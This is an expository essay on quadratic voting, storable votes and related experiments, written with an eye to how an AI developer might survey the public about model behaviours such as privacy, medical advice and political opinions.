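Giving everyone equal credits keeps richer voters from buying more votes, but the votes then measure only how much a voter cares about each question relative to the others. Suppose everyone has 100 credits for a ballot. A voter who expects every question to be equally close does best by casting votes in proportion to how much she cares about each one. She spends all 100 credits however much she cares about the ballot as a whole, because they have no other use.

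Suppose a woman would lose 40 units if a model answered questions about private individuals and 30 if it stopped giving detailed medical advice. She casts 8 votes on the first issue and 6 on the second, which uses 64 + 36 = 100 credits. As with the points in Casella and Sanchez's survey, a man who cares a tenth as much about everything would cast the same votes.

The budget also favours people who care about only one question. Someone who cares only about privacy can cast 10 votes on it, while someone who cares just as much about privacy, and equally about three other questions, can cast only 5 on each.

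Lalley and Weyl apply their result to credits by assuming that society considers the distribution of credits fair and measures total benefit in credits. They also assume that unspent credits keep their value for later votes, which isn't true in a one-off survey.

When voters have equal budgets, the developer learns more about their priorities if casting n votes on a question takes n² credits than if each vote takes 1 credit. At the fixed rate, a purely strategic voter puts all 100 credits on the question where she expects them to achieve the most, so the developer learns only which question that was.

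### Linking decisions

Vote budgets reveal how strongly people care about each issue because they link decisions that a group would otherwise make separately. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows how this works in general.

Suppose two people disagree about two decisions, and each has 2 units at stake in one and 1 unit in the other. If they settle each decision separately, both will always claim to have 2 units at stake, so they can only toss a coin, and each can expect to gain 1.5 units in total. If they instead settle both decisions together and each may claim 2 units only once, each does best to use that claim on the decision that matters more to her. When those are different decisions, each wins the one she cares about more and gains 2 units.

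Jackson and Sonnenschein extend this to many decisions by giving each person a quota for every possible answer, based on how common that answer is in the population. They prove that, as the number of decisions grows, people do best by answering almost truthfully, and the results approach those of full honesty. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) note in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* that a person whose preferences don't fit the quota can't be completely truthful. For example, someone with three strong objections and a quota of two has to understate one of them.

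The proof assumes that the organiser knows how common each intensity of preference is, and that a person's intensity on one decision is unrelated to her intensity on the next. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI behaviours. People who object strongly to a model answering questions about private individuals may also object to it remembering their own conversations. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a related problem, in which one party leaves several decisions to a better-informed agent, and finds that linking the decisions brings no benefit in the worst case when nobody knows how they are related. Linking may still help in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

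Storable votes are a simpler way to link decisions. Each member of a committee gets one regular vote on every proposal, plus a stock of bonus votes she can use whenever she likes. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2003) prove that a member's best strategy is to cast at least as many votes on a proposal when she cares more about it. In one case, two members with two bonus votes each vote on two proposals, and winning is worth anywhere from 0 to 100 to a member. On the first proposal, a member should use both bonus votes if winning is worth more than 50 to her and save them otherwise.

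In theory, storable votes achieve 93.7 per cent of the largest possible total benefit, compared with 90 per cent for ordinary voting. With six members, the figures are 96.6 and 95.1 per cent. But with three, ordinary voting achieves 97.3 per cent, while storable votes achieve between 96.3 and 97.3 per cent, depending on which equilibrium the members reach. Ordinary votes in a committee of three can't tie, so bonus votes have less room to improve the outcome.

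*A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) proposes giving each voter one bonus vote to use on any of several referendums. When nothing distinguishes the referendums in advance, each voter should use it on the one she cares about most. In large electorates, the gain over majority voting shrinks towards zero if both sides care equally, but persists if the sides are equal in number and one has generally stronger preferences.

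A bonus vote is less likely to matter on an issue that attracts many other bonus votes, so voters should consider how popular each issue is. If 60 per cent of voters are expected to use their bonus vote on privacy and 10 per cent on humour, Casella and Gelman's formula implies that a voter should use hers on privacy only if she cares about it at least 1.47 times as much as about humour. If the difference is smaller, her choice reveals what she expects other people to do as well as what she wants.

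### Duplicate identities and collusion

Quadratic voting makes duplicate identities particularly rewarding. A person with 100 credits in one account can cast 10 votes. If she splits the credits among 100 accounts, she can cast one vote from each for 1 credit, or 100 votes in total. To cast 100 votes from a single account, she would need 10,000 credits.

This calculation applies when people can buy or transfer credits. If the organiser instead gives every account its own 100 credits, a person with 100 accounts can cast 1,000 votes instead of 10, the same hundredfold gain as in an ordinary election. Weyl estimated that in an election the size of California's, one person posing as one or two dozen voters could make a real difference under quadratic voting with money if nobody expected it. He thought the authorities would probably notice the large purchases. An online consultation with free credits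 has no purchases to notice, so the organiser has to check that each account belongs to a different person.

Real people can also collude. Suppose Ana cares only about privacy and Ben only about medical advice, and each has 100 credits. Acting alone, each casts 10 votes on the question they care about. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two questions, each casts about 7.1 votes on each. Each question then gets about 14.1 votes instead of 10, an increase of 41 per cent.

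A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Quadratic voting and collusion* asks how collusion differs from ordinary political solidarity, such as the Teamsters union allying with the civil rights movement. Another replies that collusion defeats the purpose of the quadratic price. The second view is more relevant to a developer trying to measure how strongly people care about an issue. Ben's 7.1 votes on privacy make him appear concerned about it when he isn't.

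Each partner has a reason to break the deal. Once Ben has voted, Ana could spend all her credits on privacy, and a secret ballot would stop him from finding out. In Weyl's calculations for California, three to seven extreme voters could do serious damage if they kept their agreement and nobody suspected them. The group would need nearly 100 members if each could back out, and about 1,000 if other voters expected a conspiracy and bought more votes in response. AI assistants could weaken this protection if they can find partners for their users and show one another how they voted.

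### Control of the agenda

The choice of questions can decide the result even when every voter is honest. Suppose a ballot has six questions, and one is whether the model should answer questions about private individuals. Thirty-five people object and care about nothing else, so each casts 10 votes against it. The other 65 want the model to answer but care equally about all six questions, so each casts about 4.1 votes for it. The objectors win by 350 votes to 265.

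The developer then splits the question into three, about a person's address, family and job. The objectors now cast about 5.8 votes on each. The other 65 divide their credits equally among eight questions and cast about 3.5 votes on each. The objectors lose all three by 230 to 202, although nobody's opinion has changed.

This could easily happen by accident, since a team that knows a lot about privacy will think of more questions about it. Adding an unrelated question that alarms the objectors would also draw credits away from privacy. A developer should therefore let people outside the company help choose the questions, and it should merge any that cover the same concern before anyone votes.

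### Assistants that predict close votes

Vote budgets are not strategyproof. A credit is more likely to change the result when the question is close, so a strategic voter spends her credits based on how much she cares about each question multiplied by her chance of changing the result. Most people don't have the time or information to do this well, but an AI assistant could do it for everyone.

Suppose a woman cares 4 units about privacy and 3 units about whether the model should share political opinions. If both votes look equally close, she casts 8 votes on privacy and 6 on political opinions. But her assistant has read the polls and predicts that the privacy vote will be one-sided, which makes a vote on political opinions ten times as likely to change the outcome, so the assistant casts 1.3 votes on privacy and 9.9 on political opinions. The developer would conclude that she cares more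 than seven times as much about political opinions as about privacy, even though she cares more about privacy.

*Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes an extreme case in which contests differ in how popular each side is, but the two sides feel equally strongly. All voters then use their bonus vote in the contest they expect to be closest. The results are the same as under majority voting, which is already efficient in this case, but the bonus votes measure how close the contests looked rather than how much voters cared about them.

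If everyone has a similar assistant, the ballot may still produce reasonable decisions. The assistants all use the same forecast on any single question, so people who care more still tend to cast more votes on it. But comparisons between questions become unreliable. If only some people have an assistant, decisions get worse too, because the woman with a forecast casts 9.9 votes on political opinions, while someone with identical preferences but no forecast casts 6.

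The developer can keep running totals secret to make forecasting harder, but it can't stop assistants from reading opinion polls. It could also ask people before they vote which questions they expect to be close. If votes follow those expectations, the votes are poor evidence of which questions matter most.

### A ballot on six AI behaviours

Suppose a developer gives 100 credits to each of 1,000 people, after checking that they are all real and taking part only once. It shows the questions in random order and keeps the totals secret until the ballot closes. The results might look like this:

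| Should the model... | People for and against | Average votes each, for and against | Total votes, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about private individuals? | 510 / 490 | 2 / 6 | 1,020 / 2,940 |
| Suggest doses of common medicines? | 700 / 300 | 4 / 4 | 2,800 / 1,200 |
| Joke about religion? | 550 / 450 | 2 / 3 | 1,100 / 1,350 |
| Share political opinions when asked? | 400 / 600 | 3 / 4 | 1,200 / 2,400 |
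| Write graphic violence in fiction for adults? | 550 / 450 | 3 / 3 | 1,650 / 1,350 |
| Remember past conversations by default? | 650 / 350 | 3 / 4 | 1,950 / 1,400 |

On four of the questions, the headcount and the vote total give the same result. On the question about private individuals, a narrow majority wants the model to answer, but the objectors used three times as many votes each as the supporters. The developer can infer that this question ranks much higher among the objectors' concerns than among the supporters', but not that each objector has three times as much at stake, because the supporters might care more about all the questions.

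The votes favour refusing by 2,940 to 1,020, so answering would be the utilitarian choice only if the supporters cared on average at least 2.9 times as much as the objectors about everything on the ballot. That is possible, but the developer would need some reason to believe it, such as evidence that the supporters rely on the model for their work. Without one, refusing is the safer choice.

The same test is much less conclusive on religious jokes. The votes again favour the smaller side, but only by 1,350 to 1,100, so a difference of 23 per cent in how much the two sides care overall would change the result. A few forecasts by AI assistants or a slightly different list of questions might also change it. A developer could reasonably leave this choice to individual users.

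A man who doesn't care about any of the six questions may still spend all 100 credits on a whim if they expire when the ballot closes, because he has no reason to hold back. If he can save them for next year's ballot, as with storable votes, he will probably spend fewer this year, giving more influence to the people who care about this year's questions. Saving can't help a woman who cares ten times as much as he does about every question in both years, because she has the same number of credits as he does to spread over them.

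## What experiments with vote budgets have found

In theory, people with a limited budget of votes spend most of it on what matters most to them. Researchers have tested whether real people do this, mainly by comparing their votes with how they then used their money or time, and by simulating elections from survey answers. A few trials have also used vote budgets to choose how an AI model should behave.

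### Checking votes against behaviour

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, ran the most useful of these tests. In October 2018, they surveyed 3,551 US citizens from a panel designed to represent the population. The survey covered ten policies, such as stricter gun laws, a wall on the Mexican border and a $15 minimum wage. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats:

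- **Rating scale:** People said whether they favoured or opposed each policy, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little. Answers ran from −3 to +3.
- **Rating scale with an importance question:** People also said how important each issue was to them personally, from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two answers, so somebody who strongly favoured a policy and found it extremely important scored 3 × 5 = 15.
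- **Quadratic voting:** People had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies.

The researchers then gave everyone chances to act on their opinions. Right after the survey, they told people that 40 respondents would win $100 and asked how much they would donate if they won. Each person could give to one of four groups, which campaigned for or against gun control or immigration, and keep the rest. The researchers later discovered that their funding rules prohibited political donations, so the winners received the full $100. The choices are still informative because nobody knew this when they made them.

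Four months later, 1,569 of the same people completed two more tasks. In one, they could write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers counted the characters they wrote. In the other, they decided how much lottery money to give to a political independent. After learning that this person had supported immigration and opposed gun control, they could change the amount. Someone who wanted both stricter gun laws and more immigration had to decide which issue mattered more.

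Answers on the ordinary rating scale matched people's behaviour fairly well. People who chose the strongest answers donated and wrote more than people who chose milder ones. But on gun control, most people chose the strongest answer in favour, including many who donated little. Under quadratic voting, answers were more spread out, and people who donated less tended to cast fewer votes.

To compare the formats, the researchers estimated how much behaviour changed from the lowest to the highest answer in each. The table shows how much larger this change was with one format than with another, in standard deviations of the behaviour. Standard errors are in brackets, and a difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

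| Behaviour | Quadratic voting compared with rating scale | Importance question compared with rating scale | Quadratic voting compared with importance question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | +0.59 (0.14) | +0.20 (0.10) | +0.38 (0.14) |
| Donation on immigration | +0.37 (0.13) | +0.19 (0.10) | +0.17 (0.14) |
| Length of letter on abortion | +0.68 (0.21) | +0.38 (0.17) | +0.36 (0.22) |
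| Money taken back from the independent, in dollars | +0.46 (0.34) | +0.39 (0.33) | −0.06 (0.35) |
| Money taken back, as a share of the gift | +0.98 (0.37) | +0.38 (0.33) | +0.49 (0.37) |

One standard deviation of gun donations was about $33.50. The gap in donations between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters of gun control was therefore about $20 larger with quadratic voting than with the rating scale, and about $13 larger than with the importance question.

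The table leaves out the letters on the minimum wage because the published results for them are hard to reconcile. In the paper's text, quadratic voting's effect is at least twice the rating scale's, but the reported difference between the two effects is only 0.03.

Quadratic voting clearly beat the importance question only on gun donations. It still did better when Cavaillé and colleagues combined the two donation tasks (p = 0.004), but when they combined the later tasks, which had less than half as many participants, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.27).

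The size of these differences also depends on how people use each scale. Suppose people fall in exactly the same order on two surveys, but their answers cover the whole scale on the first and only the middle half on the second. Donations then rise by the same amount over half the distance on the second survey, so its answers appear to have twice the effect, although they predict donations no better. Quadratic voting tends to compress answers in this way. Somebody who spreads 100 credits evenly over ten policies casts about 3.2 votes on each, less than halfway to the seven votes that the researchers treated as the maximum. On the rating scale, she can give the strongest answer to all ten. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in the answers grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed about the same.

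The results on equal pay are harder to explain in this way. Almost everyone strongly supported requiring employers to pay women and men the same for the same work, so their ratings barely differed. Under quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes cast for the policy. People who were closer to having a child also cast more votes for paid parental leave. The people with the most to gain from these policies seem to have used more of their votes on them.

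All these comparisons are between different people, and on particular issues, those who cast more votes tended to do more. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use votes to compare how much people care.

Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that an importance question may be enough for less politicised issues. Many questions about AI behaviour are probably less politicised. An importance question is also easier to use than quadratic voting, which needed a 90-second training video and had a dropout rate of 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the other formats.

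However, respondents in this survey had little reason to exaggerate, because their answers didn't decide any policy. Since a budget limits exaggeration, quadratic voting could have a larger advantage in a real decision.

### Budget size, price and interface

In an earlier study, *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues randomly assigned people to a quadratic voting survey or a rating scale. They found initial evidence that quadratic voting gave a clearer picture of what the most intensely motivated people wanted. Much of this evidence concerned how people engaged with the survey and revised their answers. It shows that people took the task seriously, but a donation is more direct evidence of how much they cared. Unlike Cavaillé and colleagues, Quarfoot and colleagues found no difference in how many people dropped out.

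Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) describes two experiments, one about charities and one about features of online video. The researchers asked people how much of a $35 prize they would donate to each option if they won. Votes from a quadratic survey matched these amounts significantly better than rating-scale answers did, and medium and large vote budgets worked better than small ones.

Voters with a small budget can't express some differences in how much they care about issues. Suppose a woman cares 1.5 times as much about privacy as about medical advice. With 13 credits, she can cast three votes on privacy and two on medical advice, which matches her priorities exactly. With 5 credits, she can cast two votes on privacy and one on medical advice, which makes privacy look twice as important, or one vote on each, which makes them look equally important. Allowing fractional votes would solve this but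 make the ballot harder to understand.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the quadratic price. Having to compare issues under a budget might help just as much if every vote cost the same. Cavaillé and colleagues leave this question to future research. If a fixed price worked as well, a developer could use a simpler ballot, at least in surveys where people have no reason to vote strategically.

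Research on interfaces offers only limited guidance. Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, added vote budgets to a website that cities use to let residents choose public projects, and tested ballots with 27 students in Switzerland. The students rated a ballot that let them spread points freely at 7.63 out of 10 for expressing their preferences, and a ranking at 6.06. Wellings and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but their p-value of 0.15 is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Three-quarters preferred the points ballot, yet when asked in general terms, the students leaned towards simple methods over more accurate but complex ones. They also liked a bar that showed how many points they had left, which would be easy to copy.

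### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez asked what would have happened if vote budgets had decided real ballot measures. The 647 Californians in their study said how they would vote on proposals to allow bilingual classes in public schools, make police check immigration status, delay teachers' tenure, and require public votes on large infrastructure projects. They also divided 100 points among the proposals. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two voting systems.

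About half of the participants received a bonus vote to add to their ordinary vote on any one proposal, which is a simple form of storable votes. The others used a simplified version of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. Concentrating on fewer proposals made each vote stronger but reduced the total weight of a person's votes from 4 to as little as 2. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposal that passed.

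Quadratic voting and the bonus vote both produced the same results as majority voting on all four proposals. One set of results is little evidence of how a system would usually perform, so Casella and Sanchez simulated more elections. They drew 313 responses at random from the 313 usable ones in the quadratic voting group, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all, and counted the votes again. They repeated this 10,000 times, and did the same for the 306 people in the bonus vote group.

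They judged each result by how much of the possible improvement over tossing a coin it achieved:

share achieved = (points on the winning sides − points expected from coin tosses) / (highest possible points − points expected from coin tosses)

Suppose the two sides of one proposal have 6,000 and 4,000 points, and the two sides of another have 5,100 and 4,900. The best possible result is worth 11,100 points, and coin tosses would produce 10,000 on average. If the stronger side wins the first vote but loses the second, the result is worth 10,900 points, which is 82 per cent of the possible gain over coin tosses (900 / 1,100). The loss is relatively small because the second vote was close.

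The next table shows averages over four assumptions about how people vote, ranging from their actual choices to the theoretically recommended strategy. A "minority victory" occurs when the side with fewer supporters wins the vote on a proposal.

| | Bonus vote group | Quadratic voting group |
|---|---|---|
| Share achieved by majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Share achieved by the new system | 85% | 98% |
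| Simulations with a minority victory | 35% | 30% |
| Of those, simulations in which total points fell | 11% | 31% |

In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, an early version of the paper, Casella and Sanchez (2019) concluded that quadratic voting achieved higher average welfare than storable votes but caused more minority victories that lowered welfare. Both can be true if the losses are small and the gains are large. For example, if two minority victories each lower welfare by 50 points and a third raises it by 500, two of the three do harm, but total welfare still rises by 400.

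But the two groups differed in how much room there was for improvement. In the bonus vote group, a majority of 129 to 125 opposed the immigration proposal, but its supporters had given it more points, so a minority victory would have been an improvement. In the quadratic voting group, the majority was right on all four proposals, so overturning it was more likely to do harm. This difference was probably just chance.

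The published version therefore also combines the two groups and models how everyone would have voted under each system. Quadratic voting then achieved 97 per cent of the possible improvement, the bonus vote 94 per cent and majority voting 89 per cent. Quadratic voting still produced more minority victories, in 34 per cent of simulations compared with 18 per cent under the bonus vote. But when the minority won, total points fell about equally often under the two systems (13 and 14 per cent). None of the differences in average welfare were statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one system over the other.

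People's actual votes were less effective than the averages suggest. In simulations using these votes, total points fell in 28 per cent of minority victories under the bonus vote system and 36 per cent under quadratic voting. About a quarter of people used their bonus vote on something other than their top priority. With quadratic voting, 40 per cent chose the single strongest vote, although it was the best choice for only 24 per cent. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting worked better when everyone also had ordinary votes, because these limited the damage from putting too much on one proposal.

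Because their measure of welfare comes from the points, the experiment mostly tests whether people's votes match the priorities they had just reported.

### Earlier experiments with storable votes

In an earlier laboratory experiment, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey told participants how much winning each decision was worth to them. Participants generally used more votes when more was at stake, though not exactly as many as would have been optimal in theory. The total benefit still came close to the theoretical prediction, so the system helped without participants having to work out the perfect strategy.

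Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, used preferences that people already had. During Columbia University's 2006 student elections, they asked voters to rank the importance of the contests and say where they would use a bonus vote. The researchers then simulated elections from the answers.

When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it won at least one contest in 15 to 30 per cent of simulations, and 85 to 95 per cent of its wins increased total welfare. When both sides cared equally, the bonus vote helped less and its effects varied more. A developer would want this pattern, but the students never cast the bonus votes, and the researchers did not randomly assign any students to a different system.

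### Votes on how AI models behave

The Inclusive.AI project is the closest any of these experiments comes to the developer's problem. It is an online platform, tested as part of an OpenAI initiative on democratic input, where people discuss an AI model's behaviour and then vote on how to change it. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, tested it with 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria, and 75 blind people in the United States. (A DAO is an organisation whose members make decisions by voting through a blockchain.)

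Sharma and colleagues asked participants to consider how an image generator should respond to the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", which had produced a female nurse and a male CEO. Participants discussed this with a chatbot and then with one another, before dividing tokens among four options for the model. The researchers randomly assigned them to quadratic voting or to weighted voting, in which people divide their voting power directly among the options. They also randomised whether everybody had the same number of tokens or a fifth of participants had 80 per cent of them.

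These are the average shares of tokens for participants with equal numbers of tokens:

| Option | International group, quadratic | International group, weighted | Blind US group, quadratic | Blind US group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 16% | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Use additional information about the user | 16% | 25% | 21% | 18% |
| Track and apply the user's preferences | 32% | 32% | 28% | 36% |
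| Add specific flags or tags to requests | 26% | 21% | 33% | 41% |

The voting method had a statistically detectable effect in the international group (p = 0.02), mainly because quadratic voters gave fewer tokens to the option of using more information about them. In the blind US group, the effect could easily have been chance (p = 0.38). In each group in the table, the same option came first under both methods.

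Many of the project's other findings are about how participants felt about the process. They rated quadratic voting as fairer than weighted voting, by about 0.4 points, but rated it slightly lower on civil liberties and participatory democracy. Nobody in the experiment used one person, one vote, so it can't establish Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants significantly more influence than they would have had under that system.

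*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment that asked 114 US users how a model should interpret a video of a presidential debate. It compared the same two voting methods and distributions of tokens. In all four versions, providing more specific facts received the most tokens (between 33 and 43 per cent on average), followed by analysing the speakers' emotions, adding a way for users to give feedback, and keeping the current model. Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, although the order of the options did not change in this experiment.

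In theory, strategic voters should concentrate their tokens when each vote takes the same number of tokens, and spread them out more under quadratic voting. If everyone in the weighted group with equal tokens had put all their tokens on one option, the shares given to the favourite would have had a standard deviation of about 0.49. The actual figure was 0.23, compared with 0.34 under quadratic voting. So people in the weighted group seem to have spread their tokens widely, even though concentrating them would have been more effective. They were probably expressing their priorities more than trying to win, which makes their votes easier to interpret. This advantage could disappear if AI assistants voted strategically for their users.

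These trials show that ordinary users can use a vote budget to give instructions about AI behaviour, but not that the budget measured how much they cared about that behaviour. Each trial covered a single topic, so someone with no interest in how image generators draw nurses had nothing else to spend her tokens on. A developer would learn more by putting image stereotypes, medical advice and privacy on the same ballot. Participants also had reason to doubt that their votes mattered, and some said they doubted developers would follow the results.

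### Legislators and hackathon judges

Vote budgets have also contributed to real decisions. According to Gitcoin, which uses quadratic methods in its own grants and so has a reason to promote them, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which spending bills to prioritise. Each legislator had the same number of credits and voted anonymously. In January 2024, a court found that the anonymous voting conflicted with the state's open meetings laws.

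This is awkward for quadratic voting, because secret ballots discourage collusion. A developer can more easily keep individual ballots secret, though, because its survey participants, unlike legislators, don't owe the public an account of how they vote.

Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a national competition for public-interest technology, lets judges and citizens divide credits among the competing teams. This suggests that quadratic voting can work outside a research study. But neither Colorado nor Taiwan randomly assigned some voters to a different system, so these cases don't show whether quadratic voting led to better choices.

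### Scarce signals where applying is nearly free

On dating sites and in job markets, people can often contact far more people than they are seriously interested in. Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle tested a remedy in a field experiment on a Korean dating site. Participants could attach a "virtual rose" to a few of their proposals. The roses were free, but most participants had only two, so a rose given to one person couldn't go to another. A randomly chosen group had eight.

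Proposals with a rose were more likely to succeed, especially when the recipient was less sought-after than the sender. People may have used their roses on proposals that were already promising, so this comparison doesn't prove that the roses helped. Some people were randomly given more roses than others, and they had more proposals accepted, which is better evidence.

This shows that recipients took a scarce signal seriously even though it was free to send, but not how accurately the roses measured interest, since a rose can flatter a recipient even if the sender just had one left over.

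US medical residency programmes, which train doctors after medical school, have a similar problem. Applicants can apply to dozens of programmes, and each programme receives more applications than it can read carefully. Several specialties now let applicants send a limited number of signals to the programmes that interest them most. Applicants are more likely to get interviews at programmes they signal, but this evidence is observational, and applicants may signal programmes where they already have a good chance, such as one in their home town.

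Each signal is more informative when applicants have fewer of them. If an applicant sends 60 applications and has 5 signals, a programme that receives one can infer that it is in her top twelfth. If she has 30, it can infer only that it is in her top half. A developer could use the same idea by letting each verified user mark two complaints a year as especially important. Even if an AI assistant wrote a thousand complaints for a user, it could mark only two of them.

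### Ballots filled in by AI assistants

None of these trials tested letting an AI assistant fill in a participant's ballot. Casella and Sanchez collected their data in 2016, and Cavaillé and colleagues collected theirs in 2018 and early 2019, before such assistants were available. In the Inclusive.AI trials, participants talked to a chatbot before they voted but divided the tokens themselves.

*Generative AI voting* describes the closest simulation, in which researchers used language models to imitate voters in three US national elections and in a 2023 vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland, where some ballots let people spread points over several projects. For Aarau, they gave the models survey information about each voter. They conclude that fair methods of combining votes are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies. But a collective result can be right even when individual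 ballots are wrong, if the errors cancel out. If an assistant overstates one woman's concern about privacy and understates another's by the same amount, the total stays the same, but the developer is misinformed about how much each woman cares about privacy.

A developer could test whether votes cast by AI assistants reflect people's preferences as well as votes people cast themselves. It could give 900 people the same ballot on several AI behaviours and randomly assign a third of them to vote themselves, a third to let an assistant vote for them, and a third to correct an assistant's draft. Each person would then receive $20 and could give some of it to groups campaigning on those behaviours. The donations would have to be real, and people would have to make them without their assistants. If the assistants' votes predicted the donations as well as people's own votes did, the developer could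 reasonably accept them.

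## Asking a random sample and checking that each respondent is a person

An AI assistant can fill in a ballot or write a thousand letters for its user, but it can't get her into a random sample. The organiser decides whom to ask and each person answers once, so the number of messages no longer matters. But the organiser learns nothing from people's decision to come forward, and must also check that respondents are real people giving their own answers.

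### Why volunteers and samples disagree

Suppose 100,000 people use a model, and 30 per cent of them oppose a plan to let it remember past conversations. The developer invites comments. If 2.8 per cent of the 30,000 opponents and 0.3 per cent of the 70,000 supporters write in, the developer receives 840 comments against the plan and 210 in favour, so 80 per cent of the comments oppose the plan even though nobody cheated.

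More generally, if a share q of the population opposes a plan and a share s of the comments do, then opponents are r times as likely to comment as supporters, where

r = s / (1 − s) × (1 − q) / q

Here r = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.3), or about 9.3. In a random sample of 1,000 users, between 27 and 33 per cent would usually be opposed, even if a campaign sent the developer another 50,000 letters.

The developer may still have reason to consider the comments. If commenting takes everyone the same effort, the opponents may have commented more because they care more. If they care 9.3 times as much as the supporters, the plan would do about four times as much harm as good, and following the sample's majority would be a mistake. But r could also be 9.3 because an advocacy group sent its members a link. From the comments alone, the developer can't tell whether the opponents are numerous or just more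 likely to write. With the sample as well, it can calculate r and look for the reason.

People chosen for a random sample can also decline to take part. If 15 per cent of the opponents and 8 per cent of the supporters reply, the overall response rate is about 10 per cent, and 45 per cent of the replies oppose the plan. This is closer to the true 30 per cent than the comments were, but it would still mislead the developer. Giving more weight to underrepresented age groups won't correct the error if people with stronger feelings are more likely to reply at every age.

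### Small groups with a lot at stake

Suppose 0.2 per cent of people are hiding from somebody dangerous. If a model answered questions about private individuals, each of them would lose 800 units and everyone else would gain 1. A random sample of 1,000 would include 2 people in hiding on average, and a headcount would go against them by 998 to 2.

Even with a perfect measure of preference intensity, a random sample can lead the developer to the wrong choice. If the sample includes two people in hiding, the harm adds up to 1,600 units and the benefit to 998, so the developer correctly refuses. But there is a 14 per cent chance that the sample includes nobody in hiding and a 27 per cent chance that it includes only one. In both cases, the measured benefit would exceed the measured harm, so the developer would choose wrongly about 41 per cent of the time. With 10,000 respondents, this would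 fall to about 4 per cent, but the survey would cost much more.

Oversampling is a cheaper remedy. The developer could survey 200 people in hiding as well as 1,000 members of the general public. The 200 would represent 0.2 per cent of the population, so each would count for about a hundredth as much as an ordinary respondent in the overall total. Oversampling makes the estimate of how much the group would lose more reliable without giving the group extra votes, but this helps only if the survey asks how strongly respondents hold their preferences.

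The developer would also need to know how large the group is. If only 0.1 per cent of people were in hiding, the expected harm per 1,000 people would be 800 units instead of 1,600, and answering would become the utilitarian choice. Finding 200 people in hiding would be difficult too. A women's refuge could pass on invitations, but its residents may differ from people who are hiding alone.

Open comments can alert the developer to a group it hadn't thought of. One clear comment from someone in that group is enough reason to add a question about their problem to the survey. The developer can then use the sample to find out how many people the problem affects. An operator could still bury the real problems by sending thousands of invented ones.

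### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen partly by lottery, who spend several days learning about a subject and agreeing on recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the national statistical office. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by lottery, adjusting the odds so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

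Only about 2.5 per cent of the people invited were willing to take part, and they differed somewhat from the others who had answered the questionnaire. For example, 49 per cent of them had been to university, compared with 44 per cent of all respondents. The lottery reduced this share to 37.5 per cent in the assembly. But organisers can only correct for characteristics they have recorded, and they may not have recorded whether people have free weekends.

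The members heard from experts and politicians, chose five main issues and wrote 20 proposals without using AI. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the beginning.

In 2026, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held an eight-day assembly on how digital technology and AI could support people in old age. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, 376 of the 5,000 people invited applied for the 78 places. The members recommended a chatbot for questions about long-term care, backed up by local staff such as neighbourhood nurses. One member, Eva Dalyan, cares for people with dementia. She first thought her invitation was a joke because she hadn't been to university and had nothing to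 do with politics. She would probably not have answered an open call for comments.

Members of an assembly give up several days to attend, but this is poor evidence of how much they care about any particular proposal. They may care about AI in general, enjoy meetings or have few other commitments, and people on opposite sides may be equally willing to attend. Assemblies are more useful for learning how strongly members feel because members can explain what they would lose and answer questions about it. However, an assembly of 40 has a 92 per cent chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 0.2 per cent of the population, so the organisers would have to invite members of such a group as witnesses to be sure of hearing from it.

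### A deliberative poll on AI glasses

In a deliberative poll, a sample of people answer the same questions before and after discussing a subject and questioning experts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on one that Meta organised with the lab in November 2025, in which 319 Americans considered rules for AI glasses. They read briefing materials that an advisory committee had checked, then met in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. A control group answered both surveys without joining the discussions, so researchers could separate the effect of the event from other changes in opinion.

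These are the participants' answers before and after the event:

| Proposal | Oppose | Support | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide when to capture content | 55% → 73% | 18% → 16% | 13% → 4% |
| The glasses choose what to capture but ask permission first | 29% → 33% | 41% → 46% | 15% → 4% |
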